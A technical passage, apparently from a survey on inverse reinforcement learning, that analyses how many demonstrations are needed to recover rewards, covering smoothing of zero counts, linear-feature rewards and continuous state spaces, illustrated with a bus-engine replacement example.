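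An analyst can rarely set a demonstrator's temperature, but may be able to choose whom to record. A moderately careful demonstrator would be more useful for measuring how much worse one action is than another, while a perfect one is better for identifying the best action in a few visits. No single temperature suits every state, because the gaps between actions differ. The superintendent's gap of 2.2 for a fresh engine is almost ideal at $\lambda=1$, but his gap for a worn engine is zero, so no number of visits can make its *relative* error small.

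### Actions that never appear

An action of probability 0.01 never appears in $n$ visits to a state with probability $0.99^n$. It takes 459 visits to bring that probability below 1%. For an action of small probability $p$, the number of visits needed is about $4.6/p$.

Theorems on frequency estimates usually exclude counts of zero. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, for instance, proves that the squared error in the payoffs of two softmax players shrinks like $1/N$, but the underlying error bound applies only once the error in the estimated policies is smaller than the smallest action probability. Until then, a count of zero is possible. Where the log does not determine the payoffs, the paper proposes reporting the set of all payoff matrices approximately consistent with the frequencies. The tolerance of this set grows without limit as the policy error approaches the smallest action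 probability.

In practice, the analyst has to do something with a zero. Add-one smoothing adds 1 to every count, which amounts to starting from the belief that all probabilities are equally likely. Adding 1/2 has a better justification for logarithms. With a constant $c$ added to both counts, the average error of the estimated gap is approximately

$$-\lambda\,\frac{(2p-1)\,(c-\tfrac12)}{n\,p(1-p)},$$

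which is zero at $c=1/2$. With $c=1$ the gap comes out too small on average, and with a constant close to zero it comes out too large.

Statisticians in other fields have faced the same problem. *Improved estimation in cumulative link models* (2012) traces the constant 1/2 to Haldane (1955) and Anscombe (1956). *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analysis* (2019) describes it as the most common choice for comparing two groups of patients. *High-dimensional Log-Error-in-Variable Regression with Applications to Microbial Compositional Data Analysis* (2018) compares 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 for the logarithm of a random count and finds that 1/2 gives the smallest bias.

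The next table compares the options for two actions at $\lambda=1$. The last column gives the average over all logs with 20 visits when the true probability is 0.1, as it is for replacing a fresh engine. The true gap is then 2.20.

| Method | Gap if the action is absent from 20 visits | Gap if it is absent from 1,000 visits | Average error, 20 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 3.04 | 6.91 | −0.24 |
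| Add 1/2 | 3.71 | 7.60 | −0.02 |
| Floor of 0.01 on the probability | 4.60 | 4.60 | +0.28 |
| 95% lower bound | at least 1.82 | at least 5.81 | below the true gap in at least 95% of logs |

Adding 1/2 is the best of the point estimates here, but its error in a single log can be large, and its average error is small only because errors in different logs offset each other. When the superintendent replaces no fresh engine in 20 months, which happens in 12% of such logs, the estimate is 3.71, which is 1.5 too high. *Flexible signal denoising via flexible empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2016) uses a variant that adds 1/2 only when a count is zero and then moves the log-ratio another 1/2 away from zero, which would give 4.21 here.

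The formula for the average error also assumes that the rare action is likely to appear several times. If its true probability is one in a million, the true gap is 13.8. After 1,000 visits without it, every number in the table is far too small and is set by the number of visits or the floor.

The smoothed estimate also depends on how the analyst defines the states. If half of the 20 months came from red buses and half from blue ones, and the analyst treated color as part of the state, each color would have 10 visits and no replacements. Adding 1/2 would then give a gap of 3.04 instead of 3.71, although the data are the same and color has nothing to do with engines. *Improved estimation in cumulative link models* cautions against using the same constant in more general models, where the bias depends on the unknown parameters.

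The lower bound avoids these problems because it is a weaker claim. If an action never appears in $n$ visits, then with 95% confidence its probability is at most $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$, and the softmax rule turns this into a minimum for the gap. There is no corresponding maximum, which is clear if an analyst reports "at least 5.81" instead of 7.60. The drawback is that a planner needs a single value for the gap. If a new circumstance added 8 to the reward of the one-in-a-million action, an agent trained with the add-one estimate of 6.91 would take it 75% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the demonstrator.

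A sensible compromise is to add 1/2 to an action's count if the action has appeared at least a few times, and otherwise to report a bound with a warning that any reward for a missing action is a guess.

Dividing the mileage in Rust's bus records into 5,000-mile bins would leave the 16 bins below 80,000 miles with no replacements, because the lowest mileage at replacement was 83,400. The 62 bins from 80,000 to 390,000 miles would contain 124 replacements, an average of two each. Kang gives replacement as the reference action in Rust's study, so if the probabilities were estimated separately for each bin, every soft value would depend on the logarithm of a probability based on about two replacements or none.

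### States that never appear

If the log never visits a state, the analyst doesn't know the gap between any two actions there, so the smoothing rule determines the whole row. Adding a constant to the zero counts makes all actions equally likely. With two actions, each then has a log-policy reward of −0.69, and the state's soft value is zero, like that of every other state. The rule in Lazzati and Metelli instead raises each zero frequency to the floor. With a floor of 0.01, every action has a reward of −4.61, and an agent there gets −3.9 per step after the entropy bonus. An agent trained on this reward would avoid the state, although the demonstrator may have had no reason to. Their guarantee is unaffected, because it requires enough logs that every state appears with high probability.

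A state can be much rarer than any action. If reaching it takes five consecutive actions, each with probability 0.1, it appears in about one log out of 100,000, and a 99% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 460,000 logs. An analyst who can start the logs in many different states needs far fewer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that every policy spends at least some minimum share of its time in each state, and note that a sufficiently spread-out starting distribution guarantees this.

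An unvisited state doesn't affect the log-policy reward in visited states, but it can affect a normalized reward there. In a table of bus mileages, neither choice of reference action is good. Setting the reward for keeping an engine to zero requires calculating the value of keeping it forever, which depends on mileages at which Zurcher had always replaced the engine already. Using replacement as the reference avoids those mileages but relies on rare events.

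If the environment doesn't change, states that the demonstrator cannot reach do not matter. He takes every action with positive probability, so nobody else starting from the same place could reach them either. They start to matter when, for example, the city buys second-hand buses that have already run 450,000 miles. A table has a separate entry for each mileage, so even a perfect estimate for an engine at 380,000 miles provides no information about these buses. The analyst can learn about them only by assuming a connection between the states, for instance that running costs rise in proportion to mileage.

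## Counting demonstrations when the reward is linear in known features

If running costs rise in proportion to mileage, a single number gives the cost at every mileage, and every month in the log helps estimate it. More generally, the reward may be a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, and the analyst must find the $d$ weights $\theta$.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study this problem in their 2026 paper on fast rates. The log consists of $n$ independent trajectories of $T$ steps each, without discounting, and the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the temperature. The feature total $\phi(\tau)$ of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of the feature vectors along it.

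### Two ways to fit the weights

One method is maximum likelihood, which picks the $\theta$ whose soft-optimal policy $\pi_\theta$ makes the logged actions most probable.

The other method is min-max inverse reinforcement learning, which minimizes

$$\hat L(\theta)=J^\star(\theta)-\theta\cdot\hat\phi .$$

$J^\star(\theta)$ is the most that any policy can collect under $\theta$, including the entropy bonus, and $\hat\phi$ is the average feature total in the log. Apart from a term for the demonstrator's entropy, the loss is the demonstrator's shortfall from the best policy. The gradient of $J^\star$ is the expected feature total of $\pi_\theta$, so at an unconstrained minimum this total equals $\hat\phi$. If the demonstrators replaced 2.3 engines per trajectory on average, the fitted policy does too. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the method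 from this matching condition. The method finds the policy with the most entropy among those whose expected feature totals equal $\hat\phi$, and the weights $\theta$ are the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraints.

The softmax rule connects the two methods. It gives $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)=V(s_t)-r_\theta(s_t,a_t)-(PV)(s_t,a_t)$ at every step. (Values depend on the time step, but the notation leaves this out.) Adding up the steps of one trajectory gives

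$$-\lambda\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)=J^\star(\theta)-\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)+\big(V(s_1)-J^\star(\theta)\big)+\sum_{t<T}\big(V(s_{t+1})-(PV)(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The left side is $\lambda$ times the likelihood loss, and the first two terms on the right are the min-max loss. The remaining terms measure how much the values of the starting state and each next state exceeded their expectations. These terms average to zero for any demonstrator, so in expectation the two losses are the same up to the factor $\lambda$. If the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, these terms are zero on every trajectory, and the two methods give the same answer on any log.

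With random transitions, maximum likelihood and the min-max method can give different estimates. Suppose 100 people each choose between a safe option that pays nothing and a gamble that pays $\theta$ with probability 1/2, at $\lambda=1$. The gamble's soft Q is then $\theta/2$ higher. If 50 people gamble and 30 of them win, maximum likelihood uses only the choices, which are evenly split, and gives $\theta=0$. The min-max method has to match the average of 0.30 wins per person, which requires 60% of people to gamble, so it gives $\theta=2\log(0.6/0.4)=0.81$. Its estimate is higher because it attributes the five wins above the expected 25 to a preference for the prize, although they were luck.

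The min-max loss has the advantage of being convex, so descent leads to the minimum. It is convex because $J^\star$ is the maximum of many linear functions of $\theta$, one for each policy. The likelihood loss can be nonconvex when transitions are random, because it subtracts the expected next value $PV$, and $V$ is convex in $\theta$. When transitions are deterministic, this term cancels with the actual next value.

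Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a small example in which the likelihood loss is not convex in the reward parameters. It has two steps, two states and $\lambda=1$. The demonstrator starts in state $x$, where one action leads to state $y$ and the other leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. In the second step, one action gives reward $\theta_x$ in $x$ or $\theta_y$ in $y$, and the other gives zero reward. In the only recorded trajectory, the demonstrator took the random action, landed in $y$, and chose the rewarded action. The loss is 1.29 at $(\theta_x,\theta_y)=(2,4)$ and 1.48 at $(-4,2)$, but 1.64 halfway between them, and a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

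It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The two losses agree in expectation, so the curvature of the likelihood loss approaches that of the min-max loss as the log grows. On a bounded set of weights that all affect behavior, a long enough log therefore makes the likelihood loss convex too, but the log might have to be very long.

### Why the error shrinks like 1/n

Let $\phi_E$ be the demonstrator's true expected feature total and $L(\theta)=J^\star(\theta)-\theta\cdot\phi_E$ the loss that an infinite log would give. Then

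$$\hat L(\theta)=L(\theta)-\theta\cdot(\hat\phi-\phi_E).$$

Estimating the reward from $n$ demonstrations means minimizing a fixed convex function plus a random linear term whose slope shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

In one dimension, suppose $L$ rises by about $\tfrac12hx^2$ at distance $x$ from its minimum. Adding a linear term with slope $\varepsilon$ moves the minimum by $\varepsilon/h$, and $L$ at the new point is $\varepsilon^2/(2h)$ higher than at the true minimum. Since $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, the excess loss is of order $1/n$.

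Earlier proofs in effect counted the whole tilt and got rates of $1/\sqrt n$. The bound in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper on transfer requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations to bring the demonstrator's regret under the recovered reward down to $\varepsilon$. One more decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many demonstrations at that rate and 10 times as many at the new rate.

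With $d$ weights, the curvature is the information matrix $H$, which has the formula

$$H=\frac1\lambda\sum_t\mathbb E\big[A_tA_t^\top\big].$$

The vector $A_t$ is the feature advantage of the action taken at step $t$. Each entry is how much more of one feature this action brings, now and later, than the policy brings on average. So $H$ is large in a direction if the available actions differ a lot in that combination of features and the demonstrator takes each of them reasonably often. With one state, one step and a single feature that marks the first of two actions, the formula reduces to the earlier $H=p(1-p)/\lambda$.

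If $H$ were the same everywhere, the tilt would move the minimum by exactly $H^{-1}(\hat\phi-\phi_E)$. The squared error weighted by $H$ would then be $(\hat\phi-\phi_E)^\top H^{-1}(\hat\phi-\phi_E)$, whose average is

$$\frac{d_\star}{n},\qquad d_\star=\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma H^{-1}\big),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the demonstrator's feature totals. The number $d_\star$ is the effective dimension.

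Because $H$ changes with $\theta$, the proof requires a bound on how quickly it changes. Let $Z$ be the sum of the feature advantages along a trajectory. In any direction, the second derivative of $J^\star$ is $\mathbb E[Z^2]/\lambda$ and the third is $\mathbb E[Z^3]/\lambda^2$, with $Z$ measured along that direction. If the norm of $Z$ is at most $B$, the third derivative is at most $B/\lambda$ times the second. Statisticians call this kind of bound pseudo-self-concordance. It implies that moving $\theta$ by a distance $x$ multiplies the curvature in any direction by a factor between $e^{-Bx/\lambda}$ and $e^{Bx/\lambda}$. In the two-action problem, $H$ changes at a relative rate of $|1-2p|/\lambda$, which is below $1/\lambda$.

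Within a distance of $\lambda/B$ from the best weights $\theta_\star$, the curvature therefore stays within a factor of $e$ of its value at $\theta_\star$. If the estimate lands in this region, its weighted error is at most 1.58 times what the constant-$H$ calculation gives. It remains to bound the tilt. Let $F$ be the length of the longest possible feature total and $h_{\min}$ the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. A Bernstein inequality, which bounds the average of independent random vectors using their variance and maximum length, shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the tilt, weighted by $H^{-1}$, is at most

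$$\sqrt{\frac{2d_\star\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{4F\log(2/\delta)}{n\sqrt{h_{\min}}}.$$

The second term shrinks faster and is negligible for large $n$. So, ignoring the factor $\log(1/\delta)$, the weighted squared error is of order $d_\star/n$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trajectory distributions of the best policy in the model and the fitted policy is of order $d_\star/(\lambda n)$.

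For the estimate to land in the region where $H$ is stable, the log must be long enough:

$$n\ \gtrsim\ \frac{B\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda h_{\min}}\,\max\Big\{\frac{B\,d_\star}{\lambda},\,F\Big\}.$$

The condition contains neither the number of states nor a minimum probability of visiting each one, which the 2024 result required. With deterministic transitions, $B$ can be $2F$. With random transitions, the general bound is $B=2TF$, so the condition is stricter for longer trajectories.

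### An example with ten weights

Suppose that the model is well-specified, meaning that the demonstrator really is soft-optimal for some weights in the model, and that the starting state and transitions are deterministic. Feature totals then vary only because of the demonstrator's own random choices. Their covariance is exactly $\lambda H$, so $d_\star=\lambda d$. For large $n$, classical asymptotic theory gives

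$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta_\star\|_H^2\approx\frac{\lambda d}{n},\qquad \mathbb E\,[\mathrm{KL}]\approx\frac{d}{2n}.$$

In the two-action problem $d=1$, so the typical error in the reward gap is $\sqrt{\lambda/(nH)}=\lambda/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, the standard error found earlier by counting.

For $d=10$, $\lambda=1$ and $n=500$, the expected weighted squared error is about 0.02 and the expected divergence is about 0.01. At a divergence of 0.01, the probability of any event under the fitted policy, including events defined over whole trajectories, is within about 7 percentage points of its probability under the demonstrator's policy, so the fitted policy imitates the demonstrator well.

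These numbers are averages for large $n$, and the theorem guarantees much less. Suppose $F=1$, $h_{\min}=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$. With the constants from the proof, the sample-size condition requires about 295,000 trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a version without this condition, but its bound has an extra factor that grows with the largest weights allowed. If $\theta$ has length at most 3, this version bounds the divergence by 5.6, which is of little use.

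They also adapt an analysis of maximum likelihood that holds for every $n$, which applies here because the two methods coincide when the dynamics are deterministic. The analysis bounds the squared Hellinger distance (another measure of the difference between two distributions, ranging from 0 to 2) by about 0.64. This bound is more than 100 times the value that the asymptotic theory predicts, but it rules out the worst cases.

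The condition is more reasonable in small problems. For the two-action problem with $p=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, it requires about 820 visits, in which the rare action appears about 82 times. That count is not far from the rule of thumb that the rare action should appear at least a few dozen times.

### The best possible rate

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for large enough $n$, every estimator has a weighted squared error of at least a constant times $\lambda d/n$ with probability at least one half, for some demonstrator in the model. The bound holds even if the analyst already knows the weights to within a small neighborhood. The proof places at least $8^d$ candidate weight vectors in a small ellipsoid. They are far enough apart that a good estimate would distinguish them, but they produce such similar trajectories that $n$ demonstrations are usually not enough to do so.

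The constant in their proof is about 0.00015, so only the dependence on $\lambda$, $d$ and $n$ is informative. For unbiased estimators, the Cramér–Rao bound is sharper. The Fisher information of one trajectory is $H/\lambda$, so the expected weighted squared error is at least $\lambda d/n$.

When the dynamics are random, the lower bound still holds, but the min-max method no longer reaches it. The effective dimension becomes

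$$d_\star=\lambda d+\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\mathrm{dyn}}H^{-1}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_{\mathrm{dyn}}$ is the part of the covariance of the feature totals that comes from luck. In the gambling example at $\theta=0$, the number of wins per person has variance 3/16. The person's choice accounts for 1/16 and luck for 2/16, and $H=1/16$. The effective dimension is therefore 3 instead of 1, so the min-max method needs three times as many people as maximum likelihood for the same accuracy.

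Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method for random dynamics is both statistically optimal and fast to compute, even for tabular problems. For long logs, a standard statistical method should come close. It starts from the min-max estimate, which is easy to compute, and takes a single Newton step on the likelihood. In the gambling example, this step moves the estimate from 0.81 to −0.02, close to the maximum likelihood value of 0. By asymptotic theory, the one-step estimate is as accurate as maximum likelihood when $n$ is large and the model is well-specified, but this does not establish how it behaves at realistic sample sizes.

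### Demonstrators outside the model

If the demonstrator is not soft-optimal for any weights in the model, the min-max method converges to the weights whose policy has the smallest divergence from the demonstrator's. The total divergence is the sum of a term that more data cannot reduce and a term that shrinks like $d_\star/(\lambda n)$. The results for maximum likelihood are weaker in this case because they also depend on the largest ratio between the probabilities that the demonstrator and the best policy in the model assign to a trajectory, and this ratio can be infinite.

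The effective dimension is no longer $\lambda d$. Suppose each trajectory has ten choices between the same two actions, and half of the demonstrators always take the first while the other half always take the second. A model that assigns everyone the same reward gap estimates it as zero. At $\lambda=1$, a soft-optimal demonstrator with zero gap would take the first action 5 times on average, with variance 2.5. The actual count is either 0 or 10, with variance 25. The effective dimension is 10 instead of 1, because ten choices by the same demonstrator give no more information than one. In general $d_\star$ is at most $F^2/h_{\min}$, which can be large if some direction of the weights barely affects behavior.

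### Weak directions of H

The guarantee for the weights bounds their error weighted by $H$. In the example with ten weights, the weighted squared error was 0.02. If the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ is 0.01, the Euclidean error could be as large as $\sqrt{0.02/0.01}\approx1.4$ while the divergence stays at about 0.01. This happens if the whole error lies in the direction with that eigenvalue. On average, each of the ten directions contributes 0.002 to the weighted squared error, so the typical error along a direction with eigenvalue $h$ is $\sqrt{\lambda/(nh)}$.

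| Eigenvalue of $H$ | Typical error with 500 trajectories | Trajectories for a typical error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.4 | 100,000 |

Each of these directions contributes the same 0.001 to the expected divergence, whatever its eigenvalue, so the quality of the imitation doesn't indicate which weights are accurate. Comparing returns doesn't help either, because the fitted policy matches the average feature totals in the log, and so under every reward in the model it earns about as much as the demonstrators did. (The last row is rough, because $H$ may change over a distance of 1.4.)

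The superintendent's problem also has a weak direction. Suppose keeping a fresh engine costs nothing, replacing an engine costs $c$, and keeping a worn engine for a month costs $w$. The policy from the toy example then determines both costs, $c=2.92$ and $w=1.47$. For a demonstrator who discounts, the expected curvature of the likelihood loss has the same form as $H$, with discounted advantages and one term per month. Here its eigenvalues are 0.32 and 0.019 per month. Along the weak direction, $w$ rises about half as much as $c$. The next table compares two errors of length 1 in $(c, w)$.

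| Costs $(c,w)$ | Replaces a fresh engine | Replaces a worn engine |
|---|---|---|
| True costs (2.92, 1.47) | 10% | 50% |
| Error along the weak direction (3.82, 1.91) | 5.6% | 53% |
| Error along the strong direction (2.48, 2.37) | 15% | 80% |

If both costs rise together, the trade-off for a worn engine hardly changes, so the main evidence of the rise comes from the rare replacements of fresh engines. After 200 months of records, the typical error is 0.13 along the strong direction and 0.51 along the weak one. Reducing the error along the weak direction to 0.1 takes about 5,100 months of records, which a fleet of 100 buses produces in a little over four years.

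To find weak directions, the analyst computes $H$ for the fitted policy and looks at the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. The features should first be in comparable units, since changing a unit changes the eigenvalues. $H$ depends on the demonstrations only through the estimate of $\theta$, so with a rough guess at $\theta$ the analyst can do this before collecting any data. Directions with eigenvalue exactly zero leave behavior unchanged, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that they are the same for every $\theta$, so finding them doesn't require a guess. The analyst can drop them, and the rest of the theory still applies.

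More data from the same environment reduces the errors in all directions by the same factor, so the weak directions stay relatively weak. An analyst who can choose the environment can instead add demonstrations from environments that are more informative about those directions, because $H$ adds up over environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this with the same kind of argument.

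### The cost of computing the estimate

All these results assume that the analyst can minimize the min-max loss. Each descent step requires the expected feature total of the soft-optimal policy for the current weights, and finding that policy is a reinforcement learning problem. The 2024 algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour solves this problem almost exactly at every step and needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$.

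*Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that avoids solving the inner problem. It alternates between two updates that each take little compute. It updates the policy once by applying the softmax rule to the current estimate of soft Q, then moves the weights a small step toward matching the demonstrator's feature totals. The estimates come from a generative model. Because the weights change slowly, the policy stays close to the optimal one. The algorithm returns the average of the rewards from all iterations.

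They prove that on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ simulated transitions are enough, on average, to find a reward under which the demonstrator's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ more than under the best reward in the model. They need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ transitions to bring the fitted policy within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's in total variation in every state. Regret is proportional to a divergence that is at least of the order of the squared total variation distance, so guaranteeing a distance of $\varepsilon$ requires regret on the order of $\varepsilon^2$.

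These counts are of simulated transitions, not demonstrations, and the theorem's error bound does not depend on the number of demonstrations. The proof replaces the average feature total in the log with its expectation, although the fitted weights depend on the log and partly fit its noise. So it is best to read the theorem as a bound on the computing error alone and to add the statistical error of order $d_\star/n$.

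The method re-estimates soft Q for all state-action pairs at every step, which Renard and colleagues say may be infeasible in large problems. The guarantee holds on average over runs, not with high probability for a single run, and they report no experiments.

Later work has extended the approach to more flexible rewards. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) proves guarantees for a single-loop algorithm whose reward is a neural network, if the network is wide enough. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) removes the alternation and trains each component once. In the paper's experiments, the method matched or beat the leading methods at recovering rewards and took much less training time.

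## Large and continuous state spaces

Continuous states add no special difficulty when the reward is linear in known features, because the analyst only has to estimate the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove their $d_\star/n$ bound for both finite and continuous state and action spaces. But the features are often unknown. Suppose the superintendent looks at mileage, oil pressure, the age of the bus and the season, and his costs could depend on these in any way. Counting his choices in each state doesn't work, since no two months have exactly the same readings, and a guessed list of ten features may rule out the true reward.

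The analyst can instead assume only that similar states lead to similar choices, and fit a flexible model such as a neural network. The amount of data this requires grows steeply with the number of state variables.

### Fitting the policy first

Belomestny and colleagues analyze a two-step method that recovers the least-squares reward from one long log of $N$ decisions. (In this section $x$ stands for a state, because $s$ will measure smoothness.) The first step picks, from a class of candidate policies, the one that minimizes

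$$-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N\log\pi(a_t|x_t)+\text{penalty}(\pi).$$

This is ordinary classification, with the state as input and the action as label. The optional penalty discourages complicated policies.

The second step chooses the $f$ that minimizes the mean square of $\lambda\log\hat\pi+f-\gamma Pf$, weighted by the demonstrator's long-run frequencies. For now, suppose the analyst knows these frequencies and the transition probabilities.

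Their main theorem assumes that every candidate policy gives every action probability at least $\pi_{\min}$. Leaving out universal constants and factors that are logarithmic in $N$ and in the allowed failure probability, the mean-square error of the reward satisfies

$$\|\hat r-r_{\mathrm{LS}}\|^2\ \lesssim\ \lambda^2\ell\,\Big(\Delta+\frac{\ell\,D\,\tau}{N}\Big),\qquad \ell=\log\frac1{\pi_{\min}}+2 .$$

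The approximation error $\Delta$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrator's policy to the best candidate, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits, plus that candidate's penalty. More data does not reduce it. The complexity $D$ is roughly the number of adjustable parameters in the class, and $\tau$ is the mixing time.

The projection in the second step cannot amplify policy error, so most of the analysis bounds the error of $\log\hat\pi$. Maximum likelihood controls the divergence, but the reward depends on the squared error of the logarithm, which can be larger. If the estimate of an action's probability is far too low, the action adds about $p\log(p/\hat p)$ to the divergence and $p\log^2(p/\hat p)$ to the squared error. The second term is about $\log(p/\hat p)$ times the first, and this factor is at most $\log(1/\pi_{\min})$. Belomestny and colleagues prove that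 the squared error is at most $\ell$ times the divergence, where $\ell$ is 8.9 for $\pi_{\min}=0.001$.

The theorem's rate is more useful than the numerical values of its bound. With ten parameters, $\lambda=1$, $\pi_{\min}=0.01$, a mixing time of 20 steps and a million decisions, the full bound on root-mean-square error is about 0.4, even with the universal constant set to 1. Classical large-sample theory for a correctly specified ten-parameter model gives an error of $\sqrt{10/10^6}$, or about 0.003.

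### The price of many state variables

A larger class has a smaller $\Delta$ and a larger $D$. To find the best compromise, Belomestny and colleagues assume that soft Q is $s$-smooth in $k$ state variables, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. For $s=1$, this means that soft Q changes by at most a constant times the distance between two states. For $s=2$, the same holds for its slopes. Approximating such a function to within $\epsilon$ takes a neural network with about $\epsilon^{-k/s}$ nonzero weights. For fixed $\lambda$ and $\tau$, the squared reward error is then of order $\epsilon^2+\epsilon^{-k/s}/N$. The two terms balance at $\epsilon=N^{-s/(2s+k)}$, which gives

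$$\|\hat r-r_{\mathrm{LS}}\|^2\ \text{ of order }\ N^{-2s/(2s+k)}$$

up to logarithmic factors.

The exponent is poor for large $k$ because the logged decisions are spread thinly over the state space. Divide the space into cells whose sides have length $h$. There are about $h^{-k}$ cells, and each contains about $Nh^k$ decisions. An $s$-smooth soft Q can have a bump of height $h^s$ in one cell and none in the next. Detecting a gap of size $g$ between two actions takes about $1/g^2$ choices, so the bump can be detected only if $Nh^k$ is larger than $h^{-2s}$. Bumps narrower than about $N^{-1/(2s+k)}$ therefore cannot be detected, and their height can be up to about $N^{-s/(2s+k)}$, which matches the error above.

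With a million decisions, $s=2$ and $k=2$, the log can be divided into 100 cells of 10,000 decisions each, and the error is about 0.01 times a constant. With $k=20$, splitting each variable's range in half creates about a million cells with about one decision in each, and the formula gives an error of about 0.32 times a constant.

Halving the root-mean-square error takes $2^{2+k/s}$ times as much data. With a fixed number of parameters, the factor is 4.

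| State variables | $s=1$ | $s=2$ | $s=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=2$ | 16 | 8 | 5.7 |
| $k=5$ | 128 | 23 | 9.5 |
| $k=10$ | 4,096 | 128 | 23 |
| $k=20$ | 4.2 million | 4,096 | 128 |

If $s=2$ and one year of a fleet's records gives an error of 0.2, reducing the error to 0.1 takes 8 years of records with two state variables and 4,096 years with twenty.

Belomestny and colleagues use the argument about invisible bumps to prove a lower bound. Suppose the analyst knows the shaping function $f_0$. Then for any method of estimating the reward $\lambda\log\pi+f_0-\gamma Pf_0$, some $s$-smooth demonstrator makes the expected squared error at least a constant times $(\lambda^2A/N)^{2s/(2s+k)}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. This matches the upper bound in $N$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires the transition density between any two states to lie between two positive constants, which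 also keeps the mixing time short.

For $f_0=0$, the result covers the log-policy reward but does not directly cover the least-squares reward, whose shaping function changes with the policy. The same rate probably applies there if the transition probabilities change smoothly with the state, because the hard cases are narrow bumps in the difference between two actions, which shaping terms could not reproduce.

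There are two problems with the constants in the upper bound. First, the bound gets worse as the temperature $\lambda$ falls, because its constant includes powers of $\ell$, which grows like the action gap divided by $\lambda$. The stated rate leaves out this dependence and shrinks with $\lambda$, which suggests that nearly deterministic demonstrators are the easiest to learn from. Second, the proof's limit on network size is huge. For $s=2$, it is over 100 million nonzero weights per action with two state variables and over $10^{40}$ with twenty. The theorem applies only to "sufficiently large" $N$, which for twenty variables may be larger than any real dataset.

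### Learning the projection from the log

In practice the analyst does not know the transition probabilities, and the projection is hard to estimate from single transitions. Expanding the square of $\lambda\log\hat\pi+f-\gamma Pf$ produces the term $\gamma^2(Pf)^2$, which contains the square of an expected value. Suppose $f$ is 0 for a fresh engine and −2 for a worn one. A fresh engine that the superintendent keeps is equally likely to be fresh or worn next month, so the expected value of $f$ is −1 and its square is 1. If the analyst instead squares each observed next value, the squares average 2. The excess is the variance of the next value, and minimizing an objective that includes it would push the estimate toward a flatter $f$.

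Belomestny and colleagues avoid this in two stages. They first approximate the transition law with $p$ known basis functions, such as polynomials or splines. They then use two-timescale stochastic approximation, with extra unknowns that track the necessary averages, including the expected next values. Each observed transition updates the extra unknowns with larger steps and the coefficients of $f$ with smaller ones, so the extra unknowns stay close to the averages for the current $f$. These updates use a second log, independent of the one that produced $\hat\pi$.

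The error of the final reward is at most the sum of four terms, up to universal constants. In the table, $E_N$ is $\sqrt{\Delta}+\sqrt{\ell D\tau/N}$, again omitting logarithmic factors, and $s$ now also measures the smoothness of the transition densities.

| Source of error | Size |
|---|---|
| Estimating the policy | $\lambda\sqrt{\ell}\,E_N$ |
| Using only $p$ basis functions | $\lambda\log(1/\pi_{\min})\,p^{-s/k}/(1-\gamma)$ |
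| Averaging over actions with $\hat\pi$ instead of $\pi$ | $C_p\,\lambda\log(1/\pi_{\min})\,(E_N+E_N^2)/(1-\gamma)^4$ |
| Stopping the updates after $N$ transitions | $C'_p/\sqrt N$ |

The second term shrinks only if $p$ grows, and for $s=2$ and $k=20$ halving it takes 1,024 times as many basis functions. But the constants $C_p$ and $C'_p$ depend on the basis and can grow with $p$. Belomestny and colleagues do not say how fast $C'_p$ grows, so the theorem gives no overall rate for unknown dynamics. $C_p$ is $10^{12}$ if the basis consists of indicators for ten equally visited cells and the rarest action has probability 0.1 in some cell. At $\gamma=0.9$, the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ multiplies the bound by another $10^4$. These constants come from chaining worst-case bounds, so the method's actual error may be far smaller, but Belomestny and colleagues report no experiments.

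The theory also assumes that the next state has a probability density. This rules out deterministic transitions, such as a replacement that always resets the mileage to zero.

### Replacing the projection with regressions

For a normalized reward the analyst doesn't need the projection. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) introduces a method for this called GenPQR, for "Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward". Given a reference policy $\nu$ and its average reward $g(x)$, the analyst estimates $\pi$ with any classifier and then needs only the expected total $q$ under $\nu$ when the reward is $\lambda\log\hat\pi-g$. Fitted Q-evaluation finds it by starting from $q=0$ and repeating one regression. For each logged transition from $(x,a)$ to $x'$, the target is

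$$\lambda\log\hat\pi(a|x)-g(x)+\gamma\sum_{a'}\nu(a'|x')\,q(x',a'),$$

and regressing the targets on $(x,a)$ gives the next $q$. The recovered reward is $q$ minus its average under $\nu$, plus $g$. The regression averages out the randomness of the next state, so the trouble with squared expectations does not arise, and deterministic transitions are allowed.

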